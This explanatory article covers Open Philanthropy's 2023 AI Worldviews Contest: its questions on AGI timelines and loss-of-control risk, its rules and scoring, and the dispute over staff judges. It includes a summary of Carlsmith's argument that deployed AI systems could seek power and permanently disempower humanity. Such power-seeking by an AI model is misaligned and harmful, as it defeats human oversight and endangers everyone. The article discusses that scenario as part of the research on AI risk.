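# The 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest: its questions, rules and judging

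## Why did Open Philanthropy offer prizes for changing its mind?

In March 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition about the future of artificial intelligence with six prizes totalling $225,000. Entries closed on 31 May. Open Philanthropy (2023) said it wanted to bring out "novel considerations" that might change what its staff thought about AI timelines and AI risk. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. Risk here meant the chance that people lose control of such AI and suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Entrants could write about either the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work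 at human cost or less.

### Grants that depended on forecasts

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The old name, which dated from 2014, signalled openness to many causes and unusual transparency. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they stopped doing so as the organisation grew (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

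The organisation picks causes by comparing how many people or animals a problem affects and how deeply, how much others already spend on it, and what additional money could achieve. For some causes, evidence of results comes quickly. After food-safety officials in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

The value of work on AI safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded since 2015, can't be measured this way because it depends on events that have not happened. If AGI were a century away, much of the money spent in 2023 on preparing for it would probably be wasted. If AGI were near but almost certainly harmless, the same money would do more good against malaria. If it were near and dangerous, Open Philanthropy should spend more, and faster. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, later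 said in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that he had set out his views on AI at length partly because "really big decisions" were resting on them. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, wrote of "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking" in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023).

### The research that entrants had to beat

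Open Philanthropy had been trying to expose those beliefs to criticism for some years. Around the start of 2019 it set up a "worldview investigations" team to examine and write down the beliefs that drove its choice of causes, above all those about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the team that year and came to lead it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled a summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A key goal was to let a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers follow the reasoning and either accept it or show them where it went wrong. The team's model was GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets, which an outsider can at least spot-check. The team knew that most readers would never engage so closely, and a prize gives some of them a reason to do so.

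The contest page described Open Philanthropy's published research, together with material by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, as broadly representative of the judging panel's views, so entrants had specific work to respond to. Much of this work ends in credences. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and it can be defined in terms of a bet. Someone whose credence in AGI by 2043 is 20% should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then.

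Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 forecast when transformative AI, AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive. Karnofsky explains the method in plain terms in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Cotra assumed that such a system would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, and estimated the cost of training it by trial and error on the hardest tasks people do. At the prices of the time, this would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast software would improve and how much AI companies would become able to spend, to find when they could afford the training. The result was a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

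A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found the report's projections of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate. But the report projected that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent the least time on this component. A well-informed outsider might have caught an error like this.

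In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored how good current AI systems were and looked at how long comparable technological ambitions had taken in the past. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). He warned that these were not all-things-considered forecasts, since the method left out evidence. Karnofsky drew on both reports in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI able to automate science would probably arrive this century and could set off an explosion in productivity, which could make this the most important century in human history. He hoped to win the idea more attention or else to "gain more opportunities to be criticized and change my mind".

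The danger itself was Carlsmith's subject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
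4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do great damage, on the order of more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise after the first a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. If someone puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI by then at 10%, the chance of both is half of 10%, or 5%. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely can still think it would be very dangerous if it came. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%.

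It is disputed how far these reports governed Open Philanthropy's funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, asserted that the beliefs they expressed were wrong and controlled funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him to expect decisions about his institute's grants to rest on roughly the views of Cotra and Carlsmith. He also accused Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps and slightly underestimating the probability of each, which makes their product much too small. For example, six premises at 60% each give just under 5%, while six at 80% give 26%. Carlsmith had anticipated trouble with arguments in many steps and added an appendix to guard against it.

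William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, replied to Yudkowsky that, in his impression, people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Both men were relying on memory. The contest page is firmer evidence because it dates from the time, and it partly supports each account. The published work broadly represented the panel's views, but the panelists differed widely. Their credences ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

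### The Future Fund's prize

The idea of offering large prizes for changing a funder's mind came from another funder. On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened a competition with awards from $15,000 to $1.5 million. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) explained that the fund's interest in AI rested on judgement calls that outsiders had not scrutinised enough. The fund's staff thought it "really possible" that the whole concern was a misguided distraction, that they should be putting even more resources into it, or that they had the right problem but were focusing on the wrong parts of it. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted a bold test of prizes as a way of doing philanthropy.

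The fund's starting credences were those of its head, Nick Beckstead. It published them along with the values an essay would have to move them to.

| Claim | Starting credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

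The fund offered $500,000 for moving one of its credences to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75%. It tied these prizes to large shifts because they would have clearer consequences for its grants and would be easier to recognise. An analysis that fell short of the thresholds could still earn $200,000 if it became the new standard reference, or the standard critique, on one of the questions. The fund also promised $50,000 each for the three most informative analyses and $15,000 each for at least three more.

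An obvious weakness of this design was that the people with a position to defend would decide whether someone had refuted it. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in the field would admit a mistake. They therefore added a second jury of superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, whom Good Judgment Inc. would select. The jurors would read a subset of the entries that readers had most upvoted or nominated, and could recommend prizes for work that the fund had wrongly passed over. For the largest awards, this consolation prize was $200,000 or more, for up to one entrant on each question. The fund conceded that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term events, and instead presented them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

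FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, when the Future Fund's contest still had a month to run, so nobody found out whether the contest would work. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, warned that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### What Open Philanthropy kept and what it changed

In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, posted on 21 November 2022, Schukraft (2022) told the stranded Future Fund entrants that Open Philanthropy would run a new contest with the same "spirit and purpose" early the next year. One reason was that he did not want the serious work people had already put into their essays to go to waste. A commenter pointed out that writers might hold back finished essays until they knew the rules. On 8 December Schukraft confirmed that work posted since 23 September, the day the Future Fund opened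 its prize, would be eligible. Beckstead advised entrants to submit to Open Philanthropy instead.

The transfer also made sense because the two funders had relied on the same research. In explaining his numbers, Beckstead drew on Carlsmith for the risk of catastrophe and on Davidson and Cotra for timelines, and he remarked that he was "heavily citing reports from Open Philanthropy". An essay that undermined the Future Fund's position was therefore likely to bear on Open Philanthropy's as well.

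Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the pre-announcement, doubted that contests added much good work beyond what people would have done anyway. An entrant who posts as porby replied that he would almost certainly not have written his Future Fund essay without a financial incentive. He also admitted that another prize had given him a reason to hold back information so that his entry would look more novel, though he had published the information anyway.

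In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened the competition on 10 March 2023 and called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. The prizes were far smaller, with a total pool of less than half of one $500,000 Future Fund award. The top prize of $50,000 matched what the Future Fund had promised for each of its three most informative analyses. A panel of Open Philanthropy's own employees would judge the entries, with no outside jury. The doubt that Beckstead and his colleagues had raised about interested judges applied equally to these employees, since Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for eight years.

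Open Philanthropy also dropped the Future Fund's probability thresholds. It would judge essays by how much they informed the panelists' thinking, which an essay could do by clarifying a concept without changing anyone's probability. Thresholds would also have suited this panel badly. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for moving its credence in AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10%, but at least one Open Philanthropy panelist was already at about 10%, and another was at about 45%, the upper threshold. Thresholds do have one advantage for the public, because a funder that pays out on one in effect discloses that its probability has moved and roughly how far. Open Philanthropy could award all six of its prizes without disclosing any change in its views.

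## What exactly did the two questions ask?

Open Philanthropy kept two of the Future Fund's three questions and dropped the one about AGI by 2100. Each essay had to address exactly one of the remaining two.

### Question 1: AGI by 2043

The first question was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" Open Philanthropy used "AGI" to mean "something like" AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less".

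This definition is about what AI can do, so if AI could do nearly all valuable work in 2042, AGI would have arrived in time even if employers were slow to adopt it. The AI also need not have learned every task already, as long as it can be trained for a new one quickly and cheaply. Physical work counts too, so AI that could do every office job but could not nurse a patient or lay bricks would probably fall short. The word "strategically" presumably brings in tasks such as military planning, whose importance wages do not reflect.

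The Future Fund had defined AGI differently. Beckstead and colleagues asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job that any person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. In that world, AI would run entire companies, with AI managers and AI workers. The fund would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one in that imagined world. AI did not have to replace people in every job, and the fund gave emotional support as an example of work that people might still do. Human extinction caused by AI would count automatically, even though it might never appear in the growth figures.

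The two definitions can give different answers about the same system. Suppose AI could do a lawyer's work for $100 an hour when lawyers cost $300. It would fit the contest's definition because it costs well under the human rate, but it would be four times the price in the Future Fund's definition. A bigger difference is that the Future Fund's definition required AI to have transformed the world, while Open Philanthropy's required only that AI be able to do the work. Someone who expects capable AI by 2040 but thinks regulation and habit will delay its effects by decades could reasonably give a high probability under the contest's definition and a low one under the Future Fund's.

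Open Philanthropy admitted that AGI is "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely". It explained that its real concern was the existential threat that advanced AI might pose, so it also welcomed essays about related ideas, naming transformative AI (the subject of Cotra's report), human-level AI and PASTA. PASTA is Karnofsky's term for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the work of research and invention. PASTA could arrive well before AGI, because AI could speed up science enormously without being able to do jobs such as nursing or bricklaying. A judge who read a convincing essay about whether PASTA would arrive by 2043 would therefore still have to work out what it implied for AGI.

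Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound alike. A year earlier, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. The contest's definition of AGI was too loose for a betting market, where traders need to know exactly what counts, but it was workable for the contest because no prize depended on whether AGI actually arrived.

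### Question 2: catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070

For the second question, entrants had to assume that someone develops AGI by 2070 and estimate the probability of an "existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system".

The assumption let people who disagreed about timelines discuss the danger separately, but the answer to Question 2 still depended partly on timelines. "AGI by 2070" covers both AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069, and someone might think the early case much more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose an entrant puts the risk at 30% if AGI arrives before 2043 and at 10% if it arrives between then and 2070. If they think the two periods are equally likely, their answer to Question 2 is 20%. If an essay on timelines then persuades them that the earlier period is three times as likely as the later one, their answer rises to 25%, even though their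 risk estimate for each period is unchanged.

Question 2 counted only existential catastrophes "due to loss of control". Beckstead and colleagues had described two major problems that advanced AI might create. AI systems could acquire undesirable aims and take power from people, and whoever led in AI could gain massive power and misuse it. The Future Fund asked for probabilities only on the first problem, and Open Philanthropy did the same. If a dictator used perfectly obedient AGI to rule the world forever, that would be an existential catastrophe but would not count towards Question 2. Nor would it count if a group killed everyone with a pathogen it had designed with an obedient AGI's help. Someone could therefore answer 5% and still think the total danger from AI is much higher.

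On 10 March 2023, the day the contest opened, David Johnston asked in the comments under Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement whether an existential catastrophe meant something like extinction, or whether it included a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. The answer could change an estimate considerably. If humanity survived comfortably on Earth but AI systems kept it from ever settling space, some philosophers would say that it had lost nearly all of its potential. Schukraft replied that it was debatable whether failing to make good use of this "cosmic endowment" was an existential catastrophe, and that entrants could focus on more recognisable ones, such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or dystopia.

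Johnston also asked whether "an AGI system" had to be a single thing with a well-defined means of control. Schukraft answered that an essay could also cover humanity collectively losing control of an "ecosystem" of AGIs. This allowed scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence over a world run by many AI systems, even if no single system rebels.

Question 2 had a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe, as Mitchell Reynolds pointed out on 7 April. He planned to consider only catastrophes before the end of the century, and doubted that the judges wanted to hear about an AGI deployed by 2070 that goes rogue in 2500. Nobody replied to him in the thread. Two entrants with identical views could therefore give different answers, one for this century and one for all time. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% was for a catastrophe by 2070, and it allowed for the possibility that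 the dangerous AI would not exist by then, so his answer to Question 2 would presumably have been higher.

### What the panel believed

The panel's ranges of credences for the two questions are similarly wide in percentage points, about 35 for Question 1 and about 45 for Question 2. They are less similar when expressed as odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not).

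| | Lowest credence | Highest credence | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: AGI by 2043 | 10% (odds of 1 to 9) | 45% (odds of 9 to 11) | about 7 |
| Question 2: catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 5% (odds of 1 to 19) | 50% (odds of 1 to 1) | 19 |

Odds show how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's position. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. To reach the most worried panelist's view, the least worried panelist would have needed evidence 19 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, and an essay would rarely contain evidence that strong.

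The panelists' range on Question 1 matched the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds, and their range on Question 2 was wider than the one between the fund's thresholds. Open Philanthropy published only the ends of each range, so it is unclear whether most panelists were near the middle or whether those who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried.

Multiplying the two answers does not give the overall risk, because Question 1 is about AGI by 2043 and Question 2 assumes AGI by 2070. The product, which ranges from 0.5% to 22.5%, leaves out every catastrophe from an AGI developed between those dates. It also applies to early AGI a level of risk that the panelists had estimated for the whole period up to 2070.

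The correct calculation needs the probability of AGI by 2070, which the panel did not publish. Assume, purely for illustration, that it is 60%. (The Future Fund's own 60% was for AGI by 2100.) Then:

- at the low end, 60% × 5% = 3%;
- at the high end, 60% × 50% = 30%.

Assuming a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, the panelists' estimates imply a 3% to 30% chance that AGI arrives by then and is followed by an existential catastrophe from loss of control. Not all the panelists would have accepted 60%. Someone who gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2043 might have given it 30% by 2070, which would halve both ends of that range.

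### Forecasts of AGI in late 2026

More than three years later, some forecasters expect AGI far sooner than anyone on the panel seems to have expected it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply revised its predictions on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

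Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of this size by November at under 4%. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had forecast an easier milestone, AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Their median dates for it were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Forecasts that move so far in three months could easily move again, and the group warned that it had published the November update quickly and might have made modelling errors.

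The AI that Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance must beat top experts, which is more demanding than the contest's requirement that AGI do the work at human cost. Its scope is narrower, because they describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, which leaves out nursing and bricklaying. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Question 1 had no such condition, so an answer to it must allow for a pause, which the group itself is calling for across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. But a pause would have to last a long time to keep AGI from arriving by 2043, so the group's answer to Question 1 would probably still be well above the panel's highest figure of 45%.

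A much larger group of forecasters is more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the last two figures by 80% gives 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Drawing a straight line between those points gives a little over 25% by the start of 2043, well within the range of Open Philanthropy's panel in 2023. This conversion is rough because medians from separate questions need not describe any one expert's view. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance by 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

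The institute's AGI must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a higher standard of work than the contest required, but the institute excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The contest had no way to settle whether AGI had arrived, whereas the institute counts it as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. They might agree only after AI has met the standard, which would make the forecast dates later.

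There is also reason to think the panelists expect AI progress to come later than it will. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that AI had improved faster than experts expected, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

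However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This gives some support to those who expect a slow transformation of the kind the Future Fund had in mind. It matters less for Question 1, which counts AGI as having arrived once AI can do the work, even if nobody is using it for that work yet.

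## Who could enter, and how were essays scored?

Almost anyone aged 18 or over could enter the contest, and entrants needed no degree or job in AI research. Essays had to be original work in English on one of the two questions. Previously published essays were eligible if they first appeared on or after 23 September 2022. The deadline was 11:59 pm Eastern time on 31 May 2023. Newcomers had just under twelve weeks to write, while people who had been writing for the Future Fund's prize had a head start of more than five months.

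Authors could submit any number of essays, alone or with others, but could win only one prize each. Open Philanthropy's staff, their immediate families, and people in Quebec, Puerto Rico or countries under US sanctions could not enter. Open Philanthropy's grantees could enter, including researchers whose salaries depended on its grants, and their essays could criticise its views.

There were two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Co-authors split a prize evenly. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists three co-authors for one of the $50,000 prizes, who would each have received about $16,667. Open Philanthropy didn't reserve prizes for either question, though Ted Sanders, an entrant, commented under Schukraft's announcement of the winners that he had expected three for each.

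Entrants could also use Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, to sell investors a share of any prize they won, and Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would allow this. *Manifund x AI Worldviews* (Austin and Weinberg, 2023) gives the example of an author who sells 20% of her winnings for $1,000, then wins $25,000 and pays the buyer $5,000. Manifund offered $50 for 5% of the winnings from any good-faith entry, which valued each entry at $1,000. With 135 submissions competing for $225,000, the average entry was worth about $1,667, so the offer was low, but it guaranteed some money to authors who would probably win nothing.

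### The small print

Open Philanthropy's 16-page *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* contains the full legal terms. It differs from the contest page in several places and prevails wherever the two conflict.

| | Contest page | Official rules |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No formal limit, but judges expect to find more than 5,000 words harder to engage with | At least 500 words, and longer essays may score lower |
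| Judges | Employees | Employees and contractors |
| Rounds of judging | Three | "Two", followed by a description of three |
| Good-faith entry | No definition | Seven conditions |
| Sanctioned places named | North Korea, Iran, Russia, Myanmar, Afghanistan, Syria, Venezuela, Cuba | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, and the Donetsk, Luhansk and Crimea regions of Ukraine |

Every entrant gave Open Philanthropy a permanent, free licence to use and edit their essay. Before the launch, Schukraft posted a reply from Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyer, who explained that the organisation planned to draw on the essays in its research and grantmaking and needed permission to do so. Authors could not enter an essay if a journal or another contest already held exclusive rights to it.

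The rules also excluded essays generated by AI or any other software. When a commenter asked on launch day whether AI could produce raw text for an entry, Schukraft replied that authors could quote AI-generated text as an example but had to write everything else themselves. The ban predates ChatGPT. It appears in almost the same words in Open Philanthropy's *Rules & FAQs* for the Cause Exploration Prizes, an essay contest that closed in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out.

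A stranger rule barred entries from containing anything that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill of" Open Philanthropy, its staff or the provider of the prize money. Taken literally, this would have ruled out some of the essays the contest most needed. An essay proving that Open Philanthropy had misdirected tens of millions of dollars would injure its reputation, however polite the wording. Open Philanthropy alone decided whether an entry broke the rule.

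The clause was probably standard legal wording that nobody had reconsidered. GiveWell's 2022 Change Our Mind Contest had a nearly identical one, even though its purpose was to collect critiques of GiveWell's own analyses. Open Philanthropy is not known to have used the clause. Schukraft mentioned no disqualifications when he announced the winners, and no entrant complained of one in the comments on the announcement. But he gave only the total number of submissions, not how many passed the screening, so an entry could have been disqualified without the public knowing. The clause may also have discouraged cautious authors, particularly grantees, from entering.

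### From 135 essays to six

The judging had three stages:

1. One or two judges screened every essay and passed all the good-faith entries.
2. One to four judges chose at least 24 finalists from these.
3. One to eight judges chose the six winners.

To pass the screening, an essay had to meet the conditions on length, date and AI use, address its question directly, avoid plagiarism and follow the other rules. It also had to show that its author had read the relevant academic literature and engaged with it critically. This last condition also came from the Cause Exploration Prizes, but it suited the new contest less well. Much of the work entrants had to answer consisted of Open Philanthropy's own reports and Karnofsky's blog posts, and an original argument might need few citations. When an entrant asked whether to write a research paper or a forum post, Schukraft said he had no preference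 and hoped style and referencing would make little difference. The screeners therefore probably applied the literature condition loosely.

Open Philanthropy's rules required only one judge at each stage, so a single person could have screened the essays, picked the finalists and chosen the winners. Open Philanthropy's references to a "panel" make this very unlikely, but it has not published how many people judged at any stage.

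Open Philanthropy promised blind grading only for the screening, meaning that judges at that stage wouldn't know who wrote an essay. Bias was least likely to matter there, because most serious essays would pass whoever had written them. Blinding the later rounds would have been difficult, since Open Philanthropy strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays online. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), a page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists 19 essays, many under real names and all with a public score from readers' votes. A judge who followed the forum could easily have known who wrote an essay and how popular it was.

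### What earned points

Judges in the last two rounds marked each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. One was how far it uncovered considerations that changed the judge's beliefs about the probability of AGI by 2043 or the threat from AGI, which counted for 67% of the total. The other was how far it clarified the concepts that ought to inform such beliefs, which counted for 33%. The formula was:

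total = 0.67 × belief change + 0.33 × clarification

One point for belief change was worth about two for clarification. An essay with 8 for belief change and 4 for clarification would score 5.36 + 1.32 = 6.68. An essay with 5 for belief change and 10 for clarification would score slightly less, at 3.35 + 3.30 = 6.65.

According to the contest page, an essay could inform a panelist by moving their central estimate, for example from 20% to 30%, or by changing the shape of their probability distribution without moving that estimate. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, spread evenly over twenty years at one percentage point a year. If an essay persuades them that 15 of those 20 points belong before 2030, their answer to Question 1 is still 20%, but they now have a reason to spend money much sooner.

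Finally, an essay could show what research would be worth doing next by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, a point that a disagreement depends on. For example, two panelists with estimates of 10% and 45% might discover that they differ mainly over whether existing training methods will keep working at larger scales. They would then know what evidence would change their minds, even if neither had changed their estimate.

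However, the weights made it very hard to win by clarification alone. An essay with 10 for clarification and 0 for belief change would total 3.3, slightly less than one with 5 for belief change and 0 for clarification. The judges may have been more generous than the formula suggests. Schukraft wrote that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected.

The rules give the prizes to the entries with the highest total scores but don't explain how to combine the judges' marks. Simple averaging would have favoured essays that moved every panelist moderately over essays that greatly moved only one. The panelists' credences varied widely, so a strong argument that AGI was unlikely by 2043 might greatly move a panelist who started at 45% but hardly move one who started at 10%. If they gave it 9 and 1 for belief change, it would average 5 and lose on that criterion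 to an essay that earned a 6 from each.

According to the rules, judges might also mark down longer essays because they could find them harder to engage with. Reading time was part of the reason, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need 45 hours to read 135 essays of 5,000 words. Schukraft told an entrant that, other things being equal, he would prefer three 5,000-word essays to one of 15,000 words, and one 5,000-word essay to ten of 500 words. He was happy with bullet points but expected to struggle with an essay that was mostly tables. This advice made sense for essays with a single main idea, but it discouraged detailed quantitative work like the reports that had formed the panel's views.

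### The anonymous panel

The judges came from both of Open Philanthropy's main divisions, Global Health & Wellbeing and Longtermism, which worked on threats to humanity's long-run future. Including Global Health & Wellbeing staff was a modest safeguard against bias, since their own work depended less on the case for AI safety. The rules required all judges to be familiar with the development and potential risks of advanced AI.

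Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor essays to any one person's beliefs. An essay aimed at the weakest points in one judge's writing might have won a prize without being much use to anyone else. Entrants still knew the range of the panel's credences and whose published work broadly matched its views. Schukraft also wrote of what would matter "when we grade the entries", which suggests that he expected to be a judge.

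Because the judges were anonymous, outsiders also couldn't check them for conflicts of interest. An entrant who attacked Cotra's forecast or Carlsmith's six premises couldn't know whether Cotra or Carlsmith would mark the essay, and the rules had no procedure for a judge to step aside. An earlier contest for criticism of effective altruism was more open about this. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) listed all 13 judges, including Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. They promised that judges would withdraw if a conflict of interest prevented a fair evaluation, and invited entrants to request that particular judges withdraw.

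### The case for outside judges

The most persistent criticism of the contest was that all the judges worked for its funder. A commenter on Schukraft's pre-announcement had asked for judges from outside effective altruism, to test whether the movement was becoming an echo chamber. Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad commented on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement that Open Philanthropy had "quite strong and niche views" about AI, and that a panel more representative of the field would make the contest more credible.

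Thorstad mainly argued that like-minded people who deliberate together tend towards groupthink and extremism, especially if they have selected themselves and talk mostly online. He wrote that social scientists increasingly agree on this, but cited no particular studies. He thought effective altruists had most of the risk factors, and that many social scientists would expect the contest to confirm the group's views rather than change them. The panelists did disagree, with credences for catastrophe ranging from 5% to 50%, though they could still have shared assumptions about which arguments deserved attention.

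Schukraft replied that he was worried about groupthink too. He expected most essays to come from people who already shared the staff's basic outlook, and feared that the judges would miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different outlook because they were less familiar with that person's style and standards of argument. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted essays to change its staff's thinking, and "it's harder for an outside judge to represent our point of view". He was also working on a separate project with people who disagreed about AI risk to find the cruxes of their disagreement.

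A commenter called Larks defended the choice of judges more bluntly, saying the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy, not to win prestige with some third party. Larks argued that if the panel included a social conservative, an essay might win by appealing to her with arguments that the staff found worthless. Larks thought Thorstad had given reasons to hire staff with varied views and to seek entries from varied people, but not to change the judges. The example of a social conservative is weak, though, because Thorstad wanted AI experts, who would bring knowledge that the staff might lack.

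In reply, Thorstad distinguished arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. He conceded that staff judges are the best way to find the first kind, but said a broader panel is more likely to find the second. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgement of a suitably diverse group. If that group was more likely to be right, he argued, the staff's wish to update their own opinions was irrelevant.

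Mathers only partly sided with Thorstad. He cited a poll in which 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, so the basic concern was perhaps not so niche. He also asked whether Thorstad would want a university, a local council or a chief executive to make decisions in the same way. Thorstad replied that he thought foundations running scientific prizes normally put at most one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading researchers and people from industry. He said they also allow at least six months, welcome papers of normal research length, and hide authors' identities from reviewers. Mathers accepted that this made the proposal clearer.

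Schukraft was right that an outsider can't report which essay changed a staff member's mind. His phrase "our point of view" is less convincing, since he later wrote that Open Philanthropy had no house view on AI timelines or the probability of doom. He also didn't address in his reply whether the staff should have changed their minds. Open Philanthropy could have had employees score how much an essay moved them and outside experts score whether its reasoning was sound. The Future Fund's jury of superforecasters would have been roughly this kind of outside check.

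### Persuasive or correct?

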